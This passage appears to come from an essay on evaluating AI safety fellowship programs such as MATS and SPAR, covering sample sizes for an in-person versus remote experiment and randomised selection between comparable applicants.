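If 80% of in-person fellows and 65% of remote fellows found such jobs, the experiment would need about 135 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 40 fellows in each cohort agreed to take part, that would take seven cohorts, or more than two years. MATS could get an earlier answer by judging the fellows' research, or by asking mentors after three months whether they would hire their fellows.

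This experiment would leave out the carer, because she could not agree to go to Berkeley. Even if in-person places were much better, she would still have to choose between a remote place and none. To learn how remote places affect people like her, a program would have to compare applicants who received a remote place with similar applicants who did not.

SPAR already turns away enough people to compare narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones, as TARA could. It could also ask both groups whether they are able to relocate. In MATS's analysis of three of its cohorts, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Where two applicants seemed equally good, a SPAR mentor could choose between them at random, which would take no extra time and make the comparison of accepted and rejected applicants more reliable.
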